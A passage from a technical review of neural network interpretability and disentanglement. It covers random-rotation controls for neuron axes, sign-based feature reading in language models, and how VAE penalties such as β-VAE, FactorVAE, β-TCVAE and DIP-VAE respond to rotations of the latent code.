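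They also found that for some concepts, such as heads, the images that most strongly activated a rotated axis looked just as consistent as those for a unit. Over the whole dataset, however, the rotated axis overlapped less with the labelled regions. This may explain the earlier disagreement, since someone who looked only at the top few images could easily have concluded that the two were equally good.

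### Whether later layers can undo the rotation

After a layer is rotated, the rest of the network can reverse the rotation and give the original outputs. Zhou and colleagues therefore ruled out the possibility that a rotated layer has fewer detectors because it is a worse representation.

They also checked whether the later layers could learn to do this. They froze AlexNet up to its last pooling step, rotated the activations there, and retrained the remaining layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the layers without a rotation. The rotation had removed most of the detectors counted earlier but barely lowered accuracy, so accuracy doesn't measure how interpretable the axes are.

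Brown and colleagues, by contrast, found that later layers in nonlinear networks can't generally undo an arbitrary rotation. The two findings are compatible because the effect of a rotation depends on where it is applied. In AlexNet, the rotated activations went straight into a weight matrix, which can absorb the rotation, but later layers generally can't undo a rotation applied just before a ReLU.

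Retraining therefore tests whether the network's computation depends on its axes, while scoring measures how interpretable those axes are. The axes may mean nothing to a person even if retraining fails to restore the accuracy, and they may be far more interpretable than random ones even if it succeeds, as in AlexNet.

Zhou and colleagues also found significantly fewer detectors when they trained AlexNet with batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and variance. Accuracy was about the same, at 50.5% with batch normalisation and 50.0% without it. They suspect that this rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. Batch normalisation doesn't rotate the activations itself, because it treats each unit separately.

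### Changing the activation function

If the activation function gives neurons their advantage, the drop should disappear in a layer without one. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies ReLU at the output of each block. The second was a ResNet-50 trained without that ReLU, and the third was a ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point.

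As the rotation grew, the share of units that matched a concept fell in the ordinary ResNet-50, stayed level in the modified ResNet-50, and rose in ConvNeXt. It also rose in a convolutional layer inside the blocks of the modified ResNet-50.

This fits the theory that the activation function makes the neurons special. But both models without the ReLU had far fewer matching units in every basis, so the line may be level partly because there were few matching units to lose.

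A rotation adds no information, but it can increase the number of matching units if one coordinate varies much more than the rest. Suppose one of 512 coordinates detects dogs and varies 100 times as much as each of the others. After a random rotation, a typical axis receives 100/√512 ≈ 4.4 units of variation from the dog coordinate and about 1 from everything else. Roughly half the axes then respond to dogs, and the other half respond to their absence. The number of matching units rises from 1 to about 256, while the number of distinct concepts stays at 1. Whether or not this happened in ConvNeXt, it is a good reason to count distinct concepts instead of matching units, as Bau and colleagues did.

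In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) applied the tanh activation function along a chosen set of directions that mostly differed from the neurons' axes. The networks were small autoencoders, which compress images into a short code and reconstruct them. In one model, the code had 24 neurons and the function had 48 directions. If activations cluster around neurons for some reason unrelated to the activation function, they should still do so in these networks.

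To find clusters, the method sweeps a cone through the activation space like a spotlight. It takes two of the chosen directions, turns a unit vector through a full circle in the plane they span, and records at each angle what fraction of the activation vectors fall within the cone around it. In formula form, an activation vector d counts at angle θ if

d · b(θ) / |d| ≥ ε,

where b(θ) is the turning unit vector. Bird used ε = 0.9, which gives a cone that reaches about 26 degrees from its centre. If the activations cluster around the chosen directions, the fraction peaks each time the cone passes one of them. The method repeats this for every pair of directions.

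Before training, almost no activations fell inside the cone. After training, clear peaks appeared at the activation function's directions and none at the neurons' axes. There was no activation function before the code, so the clusters had to come from what the encoder had learned, not from tanh squeezing the code's values. Bird also chose an optimiser, starting weights and other settings that favour no axes. The experiment is stronger evidence about the cause than the ResNet comparison, because the preferred directions moved when the activation function's directions did.

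The method needs no concept labels, but finding a cluster of activations doesn't identify a concept. Bird had to repeat the sweep on particular kinds of images to find single directions that responded to recognisable things. A flat signal also doesn't rule out features that align with neurons. To fall inside a cone with ε = 0.9, an activation vector must have at least 81% of its squared length along one direction. If ten features are active at equal strength, each on its own neuron, the vector's cosine with each of those axes is only 1/√10, or about 0.32. The sweep would miss these features even though they are perfectly aligned.

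### What a drop shows, and what no drop shows

A drop in interpretability after a random rotation means that the neurons are more interpretable than random axes. In a wide layer, this is weak evidence that the neurons align with the features. In 512 dimensions, a random axis typically makes an angle of about 87 degrees with any given feature, so neurons could point well away from the features and still score much higher than random axes.

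Other directions can be more interpretable than the neurons. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) studied a 256-neuron early layer of a ResNet-50. They grouped its activation vectors with the K-means algorithm and took the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each direction by how similar its five most activating images were, using an automatic similarity measure that agreed moderately well with human judgements in early layers.

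The 256 K-means directions scored higher than the 256 neurons. When Klindt and colleagues split the neurons into a more interpretable half and a less interpretable half, K-means found better directions within each. The score may be somewhat biased toward K-means, since the algorithm groups images that the network represents similarly. Still, the result shows why the 80% drop in AlexNet isn't enough to determine whether a layer's neurons are its best axes. K-means directions don't have to be perpendicular, so even a search over all rotations could miss them.

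The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because superposition can produce it. If the 512 neurons in the kurtosis example instead carry 10,240 features in random directions, each still active on 1% of inputs, then every neuron mixes thousands of features. Neurons and random axes both have a kurtosis of about 3.09, so the control shows no difference even though every feature is rare and has its own direction.

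The score may also be unsuitable. Kurtosis, for instance, can't reveal aligned features whose activations are Gaussian, and a test based on concept labels can't detect that a neuron represents a concept nobody labelled. Researchers can check a score by first trying it on artificial activations with known features, both aligned and rotated. If the score doesn't distinguish the two cases, similar scores for a real layer's own axes and for rotated ones are little evidence that the features aren't aligned with the axes.

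### Reading features from the signs of coordinates

The random-rotation control matters for claims like the one in *Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, June 2026), which argues that researchers can read features from a language model's residual stream without searching for better axes. The method uses only the sign of each coordinate.

It first runs every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and stores the signs. For a concept such as "animal", it takes 50 example tokens and gives each coordinate the score

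(1 + |p − v|)/2,

where p is the fraction of the example tokens for which the coordinate is positive and v is the fraction for the whole vocabulary. A coordinate that is positive for 90% of animals and 30% of the vocabulary scores 0.80. The method keeps the coordinates that score at least 0.75, and rates a new token by how many of them have the expected sign.

Across four language models and 175 concepts, the best single coordinate for a concept scored between 0.77 and 0.84 on average, while the combined rating reached an AUC of 0.975 to 0.993. AUC is the probability that a random example of the concept gets a higher rating than a random non-example, so 0.5 is chance.

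Nalagatla concluded that the rotations learned by other methods add almost nothing, but explicitly did not claim that the standard axes are unique or optimal. The October 2026 version, *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026), extends the method but keeps the central argument.

A rotated basis would probably give good results too. If two activation vectors form an angle of θ degrees, then in a randomly rotated basis the fraction of coordinates on which their signs agree is close to

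1 − θ/180.

When two vectors are 60 degrees apart, about two thirds of their coordinates have matching signs. With 2,560 coordinates, the size of the residual stream in two of the models, this fraction varies by only about one percentage point from one rotation to another. Counting matching signs therefore estimates the angle between the vectors, which doesn't depend on the axes. If animal tokens point in similar directions, counting signs should identify them in almost any basis.

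Nalagatla and colleagues ran several controls, but none with randomly rotated axes. Replacing the example tokens with random ones shows that the scores aren't a by-product of picking the best of thousands of coordinates. When they repeated the search on untrained models, the best coordinates scored only 0.60 to 0.68, so the structure comes from training. They also shuffled the signs when predicting the next token, and accuracy fell to zero. But shuffling destroys the activation vector's direction, while a rotation would preserve all the angles between vectors and change only the axes.

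That prediction test is a good example of what is missing. Nalagatla and colleagues set every coordinate to +1 or −1 according to its sign, and the models kept 56% to 94% of their top-five accuracy. After a random rotation, any activation vector has a cosine of about 0.80 with its vector of signs. In the original basis, the cosine is usually lower if a few coordinates are extremely large, as they often are in residual streams. Signs might therefore predict the next token better after a rotation.

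Two further arguments for the standard axes have the same gap. One is from the June version, where a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each coordinate and adds up the weighted coordinates, gave 99.9% of the relevant coordinates a weight with the expected sign. Nalagatla took this to mean that the regression had learned to read the axes rather than a rotated direction. But any set of weights is a direction, and if that direction runs roughly from the average token towards the concept's tokens, its signs will match the expected ones in a rotated basis too.

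A small neural network did no better than the logistic regression. This shows that one direction is enough to read the concept, but not how that direction lines up with the layer's axes. Nalagatla took the result as evidence that combinations of coordinates don't matter, but logistic regression already combines all the coordinates, and its best weights rotate along with the axes.

The features don't look axis-aligned in the strict sense of one feature per coordinate. In the June version, the features found without labels used about 600 to 2,800 coordinates each on average. When Nalagatla flipped the signs of a feature's coordinates to suppress a concept, the effect appeared only after roughly 200 to 500 flips. Directions at an angle to many axes would behave similarly.

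The scores of single coordinates are the best place to look for a real advantage in the layer's own axes. A coordinate that is positive for exactly half the vocabulary can't score above 0.75, so the higher scores must come from coordinates whose signs are unevenly split. A rotation would change those splits in a way that is hard to predict without trying it. The test would take little compute because the activation vectors are already stored. It would involve multiplying them by a random Q, taking the signs again, choosing new coordinates for each concept and comparing the scores.

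## What variational autoencoder penalties measure, and the rotations they miss

A rotation control tests axes that a network already has. Researchers can also train a model to put separate features on separate axes by adding a disentanglement penalty to its loss. They developed most of these penalties for variational autoencoders (VAEs) and tested them on images made from known factors of variation, such as an object's position, size and colour. A penalty that has the same value in every rotated basis does not favour the factors' own axes during training.

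### The VAE objective

A VAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an input x into a Gaussian distribution over codes, the posterior q(z|x), with mean μ and covariance S. The model draws a code z at random from the posterior, and the decoder tries to reconstruct x from z. Training maximises the average, over all inputs, of

E[ln p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the log probability that the decoder assigns to the original input, averaged over the random codes, so it rewards good reconstruction. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the posterior from the prior p(z), which is usually a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. Without this term, the encoder could shrink its noise to zero and give each input its own distinct code. The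 whole expression never exceeds the log probability of the data under the model, so it is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

With a standard Gaussian prior and D coordinates, the KL term equals

½(tr S + |μ|² − ln det S − D),

where tr S, the trace, is the total variance of the noise and det S, the determinant, reflects the volume it fills. Rotating the posterior changes neither of these, nor the length of μ. Reconstruction stays equally good if the decoder rotates the code back before using it.

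### β-VAE

Higgins and colleagues proposed the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1. They hoped that stronger pressure towards a prior with independent coordinates would make the code's coordinates independent.

Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) prove in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* that this pressure has no preferred direction. Suppose the prior is a spherical Gaussian and the posterior has mean μ and covariance S. For any rotation R, replacing these with Rμ and RSRᵀ, and the decoder p(x|z) with p(x|Rᵀz), leaves the β-VAE objective unchanged for every value of β. The AnnealedVAE variant, which pulls the KL term towards a gradually rising target, has the same symmetry because its penalty depends only on the KL term.

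The theorem assumes that the whole posterior can rotate. Most encoders allow only a diagonal S, and this restriction can favour some axes.

Mathieu and colleagues also work out what β does change. For Gaussian posteriors and priors, a β-VAE is equivalent to an ordinary VAE with a rescaled code and an added reward of

½(β − 1) ln det S.

The penalty rewards the encoder for adding noise, which makes the codes of different inputs overlap more. Some overlap is useful because it forces inputs with nearby codes to be similar, but too much destroys information. Rotating the codes doesn't affect the reward.

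They tested this on 2D Shapes, a collection of 737,280 small images that vary in shape, size, orientation and horizontal and vertical position. Raising β did not improve disentanglement when the prior was spherical. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, used the same images and score, and their best β-VAE had β = 4. Scores varied widely between training runs, so neither result establishes how much β helps in practice.

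### Splitting the KL term

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, give a more hopeful account of the β-VAE. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, a mixture of the posteriors for all the inputs. If the prior's coordinates are independent, the average KL term splits into

I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

The mutual information I(x; z) is the amount that a code reveals about which input produced it. The total correlation TC(z) measures dependence between the coordinates:

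TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(z_D)) = H(z₁) + … + H(z_D) − H(z),

where H is entropy. It is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. The last part, the per-coordinate KL, compares the distribution of each coordinate with its prior.

Chen and colleagues attribute the β-VAE's success to its heavier penalty on total correlation, but rotation complicates this explanation. Rotating the code doesn't change the mutual information. It can change total correlation and the per-coordinate KL, but their sum is KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), which stays the same if the prior is spherical. Any fall in total correlation then comes with an equal rise in the per-coordinate KL, and because the β-VAE multiplies both by the same β, its penalty doesn't change.

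### One example at two angles

Suppose the codes have two coordinates, which are independent standard Gaussians. Rotation leaves their distribution unchanged, so total correlation is zero at every angle.

Suppose instead that the coordinates are independent and uniform, with variance 1. Each ranges from −1.73 to 1.73, so the codes fill a square, and total correlation is again zero. Rotating the codes by 45 degrees stands the square on a corner and makes the coordinates dependent, because when one reaches its maximum of 2.45, the other must be 0.

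Each rotated coordinate has a triangular distribution, with entropy ½ + ln √6, or about 1.396 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Each original coordinate had an entropy of ln(2√3), or about 1.242. The joint entropy is still 2 ln(2√3), because rotation preserves area. Hence

TC = 2(½ + ln √6) − 2 ln(2√3) = 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.307.

For any angle θ from 0 to 45 degrees, the same calculation gives a total correlation of tan θ + 2 ln cos θ nats. A rotation of only 5 degrees raises it to 0.080 nats, about a quarter of the maximum, so total correlation locates these axes precisely.

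The per-coordinate KL falls from 0.353 to 0.046, because a triangular distribution is closer to a Gaussian than a flat one is. This fall equals the rise in total correlation, so a β-VAE whose posterior can rotate freely gains nothing by aligning its latents with the square's axes.

### FactorVAE and β-TCVAE

Giving total correlation more weight than the per-coordinate KL means the objective can differ between rotations. FactorVAE, from Kim and Mnih, subtracts γ × TC(z) from the ordinary VAE objective. β-TCVAE, from Chen and colleagues, multiplies only the total correlation part of the KL term by β. The two objectives are the same when β = 1 + γ, because the ordinary objective already includes total correlation once. With β = 4, the extra penalty in the uniform example is 3 × 0.307 = 0.92 nats at 45 degrees and zero on the axes. In the Gaussian example, it is zero at every angle.

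Both teams needed scores that depend on the axes to test whether real codes were better aligned. Kim and Mnih hold one factor fixed while the others vary, find the coordinate that varies least relative to its usual spread, and check whether that coordinate identifies the fixed factor. Chen and colleagues use the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, they calculate the difference in information between the two coordinates most informative about it and divide by the factor's entropy. The MIG is the average of these values over all factors. In the 45-degree example, both coordinates are equally informative about each factor, so the MIG is zero.

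On 2D Shapes, FactorVAE scored about 0.82 on average and β-VAE about 0.73, with similar reconstruction error. Chen and colleagues found that β-TCVAE had higher MIG scores than β-VAE. Removing the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference in their experiments, which supports their view that total correlation is the part worth adjusting.

Total correlation can also be low because the code is uninformative. If the encoder ignores its input and always returns the prior, total correlation is zero and the code contains no information about the input. Kim and Mnih therefore call low total correlation necessary but not sufficient for disentangling independent factors, and compare models at similar reconstruction error.

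### DIP-VAE's covariance penalty

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, also wanted q(z) to match a prior with independent coordinates. The KL divergence between the two has no closed formula, so they matched covariances instead. If C is the covariance matrix of the codes, their method, DIP-VAE, adds the penalty

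λ_od Σ_{i≠j} C_ij² + λ_d Σ_i (C_ii − 1)².

The first sum pushes the coordinates to be uncorrelated, and the second pushes their variances towards 1. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the mean codes μ, and DIP-VAE-II to the sampled codes z.

If the two weights are equal, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of C − I, where C is the covariance matrix, and rotation can't change that sum. If the weights differ, rotation can change the penalty. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 1.5 and 0.5, the squared off-diagonal entries of C − I sum to 0 and the squared diagonal entries sum to 0.5. After a 45-degree rotation, both variances are 1 and the covariance has size 0.5, so the off-diagonal sum is 0.5 and the diagonal sum is 0. When the off-diagonal weight λ_od is the larger one, the penalty is therefore lower on the original axes.

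That preference disappears once the penalty reaches zero, because the codes are then white and rotation keeps them white. In the uniform example, the covariance penalty is zero both on the axes and at 45 degrees, although the coordinates are independent only on the axes.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that higher moments, such as the third, could also be matched. Third moments wouldn't reveal the rotation here, because the square is symmetric about the origin and all its third moments are zero at every angle. Matching fourth moments would help, because the average of z₁²z₂² is 1 when the square is aligned with the axes but 0.4 when it is rotated by 45 degrees.

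| Quantity | Two Gaussians, any angle | Two uniforms, on the axes | Two uniforms, at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total correlation | 0 | 0 | 0.307 |
| Per-coordinate KL | 0 | 0.353 | 0.046 |
| Sum of these two, as in a β-VAE | 0 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| DIP-VAE covariance penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why total correlation is hard to estimate

The example had an exact formula for q(z). In a real VAE, q(z) is a mixture with one Gaussian per input, so computing it at even one point requires a pass through the whole dataset. Training instead estimates q(z) from small batches, and the estimates become unreliable as the number of coordinates grows.

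The problem is that the posteriors of different inputs rarely overlap when the code has many dimensions. Suppose the mean codes follow a standard Gaussian and the encoder's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. The chance that two inputs' means lie within 0.3 of each other is about 17% in one coordinate, but about one in 56 million in ten coordinates at once. So in a batch of 64 inputs, the posterior that produced a given code is almost always the only one with appreciable density there.

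Kim and Mnih estimated q(z) from a batch and got negative values for total correlation, which is a KL divergence and so cannot be negative. This happened with a ten-coordinate code even when the batch had 10,000 inputs. β-TCVAE uses a weighted batch estimate that gives a more suitable weight to the posterior that produced the code, but Chen and colleagues note that the estimate is still biased.

Mathieu and colleagues analysed a closely related batch estimate of KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)). When the batch is much smaller than the dataset, the expected estimate is close to the ordinary KL term minus ln n, for a dataset of size n. For 2D Shapes, ln n is about 13.5, so a KL term of 10 nats would give an estimate of about −3.5. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect training, so adding this estimate as a penalty has roughly the same effect as raising β. Larger batches reduce the bias, but more coordinates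 and larger datasets are likely to make it worse.

FactorVAE avoids calculating q(z) by training a second network, a classifier, to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. Shuffling each coordinate separately across a batch destroys the dependence between coordinates but keeps their individual distributions. If D(z) is the classifier's probability that a code is real, the estimate is

TC ≈ E[ln(D(z)/(1 − D(z)))].

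A classifier that can't distinguish the two sets always outputs ½, which gives an estimate of zero. So a low estimate can mean either that the coordinates are independent or that the classifier is poor. Kim and Mnih found that their classifier consistently underestimated total correlation. It was still good enough to train with, since the true total correlation fell during training and was lower when γ was larger.

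Comparing rotations of a fixed set of codes is easier than training on total correlation. The joint entropy H(z) is the hard term to estimate, but rotating the codes doesn't change it. The difference in total correlation between two rotations therefore depends only on the entropies of the individual coordinates, and each of these can be estimated separately. This doesn't work when training a VAE, because the encoder changes the codes themselves.

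Another approach fits a Gaussian to the codes and calculates its total correlation, which for two coordinates with correlation ρ is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) chose this in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* because it is simple and robust. A high value is strong evidence of dependence, but they caution that a low value may not show independence. For example, the coordinates of the square at 45 degrees are uncorrelated, so the fitted value is 0, although their actual total correlation is 0.307.

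### Priors that favour some axes

Changing the prior can also break the rotational symmetry. For instance, a Gaussian prior with variances 4 and 1 has preferred axes. A posterior mean of (2, 0) contributes ½(2²/4) = 0.5 to the KL term, but 1.25 after a 45-degree rotation.

Mathieu and colleagues tried such priors on 2D Shapes and got better disentanglement than with a spherical prior at the same reconstruction loss. Learning the variances during training helped further. Independent Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian, also improved disentanglement but made reconstruction slightly worse. Disentanglement fell again when the tails were very heavy. The only spherical distributions with independent coordinates are Gaussian, so any other prior with independent coordinates distinguishes some directions from others.

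Another experiment used a VAE trained on pictures of clothing, with a prior that kept most coordinates near zero and a penalty that pushed the codes to match that prior. Trousers, dresses and shirts mainly used different coordinates. Changing one coordinate altered the gap between trouser legs, and changing another altered sleeve style.

*Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders* (2021) measured how rotating the code affects the regularisation loss. With a rotationally invariant prior, rotation had no effect on the loss, and on one dataset a standard VAE never separated the factors despite many attempts. With a hierarchical prior, which adds an extra network, the loss depended on the rotation angle and the model could separate the factors.

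A prior with preferred axes doesn't guarantee that the factors will lie on them. Mathieu and colleagues point out that a coordinate with a large prior variance can store more information, and so is more likely to represent something important about the images, though not necessarily one of the true factors.

### The impossibility theorem, step by step

Even an exact measurement of total correlation would not be enough if a nonlinear map could mix the factors. The impossibility proof mentioned earlier, from *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, builds such a map for any set of independent factors with a probability density:

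1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile. Each factor is now uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the result with a matrix that has no zero entries, such as a 45-degree rotation in two dimensions.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, to return to the factors' original distributions.

After step 2, the factors are independent standard Gaussians, and they remain so after step 3. The new factors from step 4 are therefore independent and have the same distributions as the old ones.

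The new factors are nevertheless thorough mixtures of the old ones. If two factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and both equal 0.5, step 2 turns them into (0, 0). The rotation leaves that point unchanged, so the new factors are also (0.5, 0.5). If only the first old factor then rises to 0.84, step 2 gives (1, 0), the rotation gives (0.71, 0.71), and step 4 gives (0.76, 0.76), so both new factors change.

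A decoder that reverses this map and then applies the original decoder produces the same distribution of images from the new factors, and total correlation is zero for both sets of factors. A plain rotation of the uniform square was detectable because it moved its corners outside the original outline, but this map bends the rotated square back into its original shape.

The theorem applies only to methods that make no further assumptions. For example, independence is enough to identify the factors if they mix only linearly and at most one is Gaussian. *Challenging Common Assumptions* concludes that assumptions are needed about both the model and the data. Assumptions about the model lead training to a particular solution, and assumptions about the data make that solution the true one.

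Mathieu and colleagues accept the proof but dispute how far it applies to VAEs. Two sets of factors that explain the images equally well can have different ELBOs. The encoder's noise forces inputs with nearby codes to be similar, so training favors smooth, simple codes, and a map as contorted as the one above could raise the loss. They make an exception for rotations under a spherical Gaussian prior, which leave the ELBO unchanged. Favoring simple codes helps only if the true factors are the simple ones, which is an assumption about the data.

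### What 12,000 trained models showed

*Challenging Common Assumptions* also reports an experiment on how these methods perform in practice. It covered β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven image datasets, or more than 12,000 models in all. Every model had the same architecture and ten coordinates in its code.

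On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the other 41% came from the random seed. In many cases, a run with a poor penalty strength scored higher than a run with a good one because it had a luckier seed.

We would expect the seed to have a large effect if the objective left the rotation to chance. But the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the seed also affects which factors a model learns. Results also vary with the score used. Locatello and colleagues describe two models that looked about equally disentangled but had MIG scores of 0.66 and 0.33. Their DCI Disentanglement scores were in the opposite order, at 0.77 and 0.94.

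These scores require the true factors, so someone with unlabelled data would need to pick out the good runs without them. Reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO and estimated total correlation all failed to predict the scores consistently.

Locatello and colleagues extended the study to more than 14,000 models and an eighth dataset, of real images of a robotic arm. They also tested whether labels from one dataset could help choose settings for another. They picked the method and penalty strength that scored best on one dataset, then compared a model trained with those settings to a randomly chosen model. On the same dataset, with a new seed, the model with the chosen settings did at least as well 81.9% of the time. This fell to 59.6% on a different dataset, and to 52.7% when they also switched to a different score. Choosing at random would give about 50%.

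### Sampled codes and mean codes

Most of these penalties act on sampled codes, which include the encoder's noise, but researchers using a trained VAE usually take the mean μ as the code. Locatello and colleagues found that as they strengthened the penalty in β-VAE and β-TCVAE, the total correlation of the sampled codes fell but that of the mean codes rose substantially.

Noise can hide dependence between the means. The covariance of the sampled codes is the covariance of the means plus the average covariance of the noise. Suppose the first coordinate has a variance of about 1 and very little noise. The second coordinate's mean is always one hundredth of the first's, and its noise has variance 1. The sampled coordinates then have a correlation of about 0.01 and look independent, even though the means have a correlation of exactly 1.

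Bonheme and Grzes (2021), in *Be More Active!*, traced most of the discrepancy to coordinates like the second one. VAEs often stop using some coordinates, whose posteriors then stay close to the prior whatever the input. These "passive variables" were uncorrelated with other coordinates in the sampled codes but highly correlated with them in the mean codes. The active variables, which carry the information, were equally disentangled in both. Bonheme and Grzes suggest removing the passive variables before using the mean codes, especially in models that are sensitive to correlated inputs.

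DIP-VAE-I was the exception in the larger study because it penalises the covariance of the means directly. The total correlation of its mean codes stayed low when Locatello and colleagues measured it with a fitted Gaussian. But the average mutual information between the coordinates, which also reflects dependence that correlation misses, rose as they strengthened the penalty.

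## Conditions that tie features to single axes

Trained β-VAEs often put factors on separate coordinates, although their objective has no preferred axes when the encoder's noise can have any covariance. In practice, most encoders output one noise level per coordinate, so the noise is independent across coordinates and its covariance is diagonal. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) showed that this restriction breaks the objective's rotational symmetry. They call this an accident because they assume engineers chose diagonal noise for computational convenience.

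### Independent noise in each coordinate

A decoder is more sensitive to some changes in the code than to others, so noise does the least harm in the directions where the decoder is least sensitive. An encoder that sets one noise level per coordinate can take full advantage of this only if the sensitive and insensitive directions lie on separate coordinates.

To put this in numbers, let c_j be the change in the decoder's output per unit of change in coordinate j. These vectors are the columns of the decoder's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives. Noise with variance σ_j² in each coordinate adds Σ σ_j²|c_j|² to the expected squared error, while the KL term penalises low noise. If the decoder's output is Gaussian with variance s², the part of an ordinary VAE's loss that depends on the noise is approximately

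Σ_j [σ_j²|c_j|²/(2s²) − ½ ln σ_j²].

This leaves out a term that is negligible when the noise is small. The best noise level is σ_j² = s²/|c_j|², and substituting it gives

ln(|c₁| |c₂| … |c_D|) + constant.

Rotating the code changes the decoder's columns but not the volume of the box that has them as edges. The product of the edge lengths is never less than this volume, and equals it only when the edges are perpendicular. The loss is therefore lowest when the columns are perpendicular.

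A linear decoder with singular values 2 and 1 stretches one direction of the code twice as much as the perpendicular one. If these directions lie on the axes, the decoder's columns have lengths 2 and 1, and the product of these lengths is 2. After a 45-degree rotation, both columns have length √2.5 and the product is 2.5, which raises the loss by ln(2.5/2), or about 0.22 nats.

With equal singular values, the columns are orthogonal and equally long at every angle, so every rotation does equally well. In the paper's supplementary material, Rolínek and colleagues tested this on points from a square, stretching one side by different amounts. The scores below are averages over repeated runs, and a perfect score is 1.

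| Stretch | Rise in the log of the column product at 45 degrees | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 | 0.017 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 0.080 | 0.98 |

Without the stretch, restarting the training gave codes at arbitrary angles.

Letting a β-VAE's encoder output a full covariance matrix restores the symmetry. When β-VAEs were trained this way on a square stretched by a factor of 2, the score fell from 0.99 with diagonal noise to 0.71, the same as for an autoencoder with no noise. On 2D Shapes it fell from 0.33 to 0.12.

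*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) describes a similar experiment that replaced the diagonal posterior with a normalising flow, a flexible distribution built from invertible steps. The flow let the codes match the prior more closely, which should have made their coordinates more independent, but disentanglement fell substantially. Independence alone therefore doesn't explain why these models align features with single axes.

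Even when the columns are orthogonal, the coordinates may not match the true factors. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) prove in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that, in a simplified version of the problem, a linear VAE finds the same axes as principal component analysis. A linear VAE would therefore mix foot size and body height in the earlier example.

Nonlinear VAEs respond to the directions of greatest variance among similar inputs. In the standard test images, those directions happen to match the factors. Zietlow and colleagues changed each image slightly to add variance in other directions while keeping the factors intact. The leading VAE methods then failed to separate the factors, while a method that learns from the order of images in time did as well as before.

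### Allen's account of nonlinear decoders

The column-length argument treats the decoder as linear around each code. Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, starts from an exact condition. If the posterior can take any Gaussian shape, its best covariance S satisfies

S⁻¹ = I + E[JᵀJ − rᵀH]/(βs²),

where J is the decoder's Jacobian, H contains its second derivatives, r is the reconstruction error, and the average runs over the noisy codes for one input. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the dot products between different columns. A diagonal S can satisfy the condition only if the average on the right is diagonal too, so training favours decoders for which it is.

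Allen then proves that a decoder turns independent coordinates into independent components of the data if and only if its columns are orthogonal and the length of each column depends only on that column's own coordinate. A decoder that turns a radius and an angle into a point in the plane meets the first condition but not the second. Its two columns are always orthogonal, but the same change in angle moves the point farther when the radius is larger.

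If a VAE and the process that generated the data both meet the two conditions, and the VAE reproduces the data distribution exactly, then the VAE recovers the components up to order and sign. The theorem excludes ties like the one between equal singular values. It doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the orthogonality condition generally rules out the rotation that proof uses.

Real VAEs meet the conditions only approximately. The exact condition constrains an average over noisy codes, and it requires only the sum of the two terms to be diagonal, not each term. Allen suggests that this is why disentanglement is so inconsistent between runs. A larger β widens the posteriors, so the pressure acts over a larger region of the code. On 2D Shapes, both disentanglement and the diagonality of the derivatives broadly rose with β when the posterior covariance was diagonal, but showed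 no clear trend when it was full. In the blog post *Disentangling Disentanglement*, Allen left open whether the result carries over to discrete data such as text.

### Non-negative activity with an energy cost

Most networks that people want to interpret have no encoder noise, but many have neurons whose activations can't be negative. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, studied what happens when such neurons are also penalized for their activity, much as brain cells use energy to fire.

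To keep both neurons non-negative, the network has to shift the square of uniform codes from the previous section until its lowest value on each axis is zero. The shift along each axis is 1.73 if the square is aligned with the axes and 2.45 if it is rotated by 45 degrees. A neuron's energy, its average squared activity, is its variance (here 1) plus the square of the shift. The total for both neurons is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 for the aligned square and 2 × (1 + 6) = 14 for the rotated one.

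The loss depends on the rotation angle only when activations must be non-negative and the network is penalized for energy use. If activations can be negative, the network doesn't need to shift them, and rotation doesn't change their total variance, so the energy penalty is the same at every angle. If there is no energy penalty, shifting the activations to make them non-negative doesn't increase the loss.

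The energy penalty also locates the axes more precisely than a VAE's noise does. A rotation of 5 degrees adds 1.04 to the energy, which is 17% of the penalty at 45 degrees. In the VAE example with singular values 2 and 1, the same rotation adds 4% of the penalty at 45 degrees.

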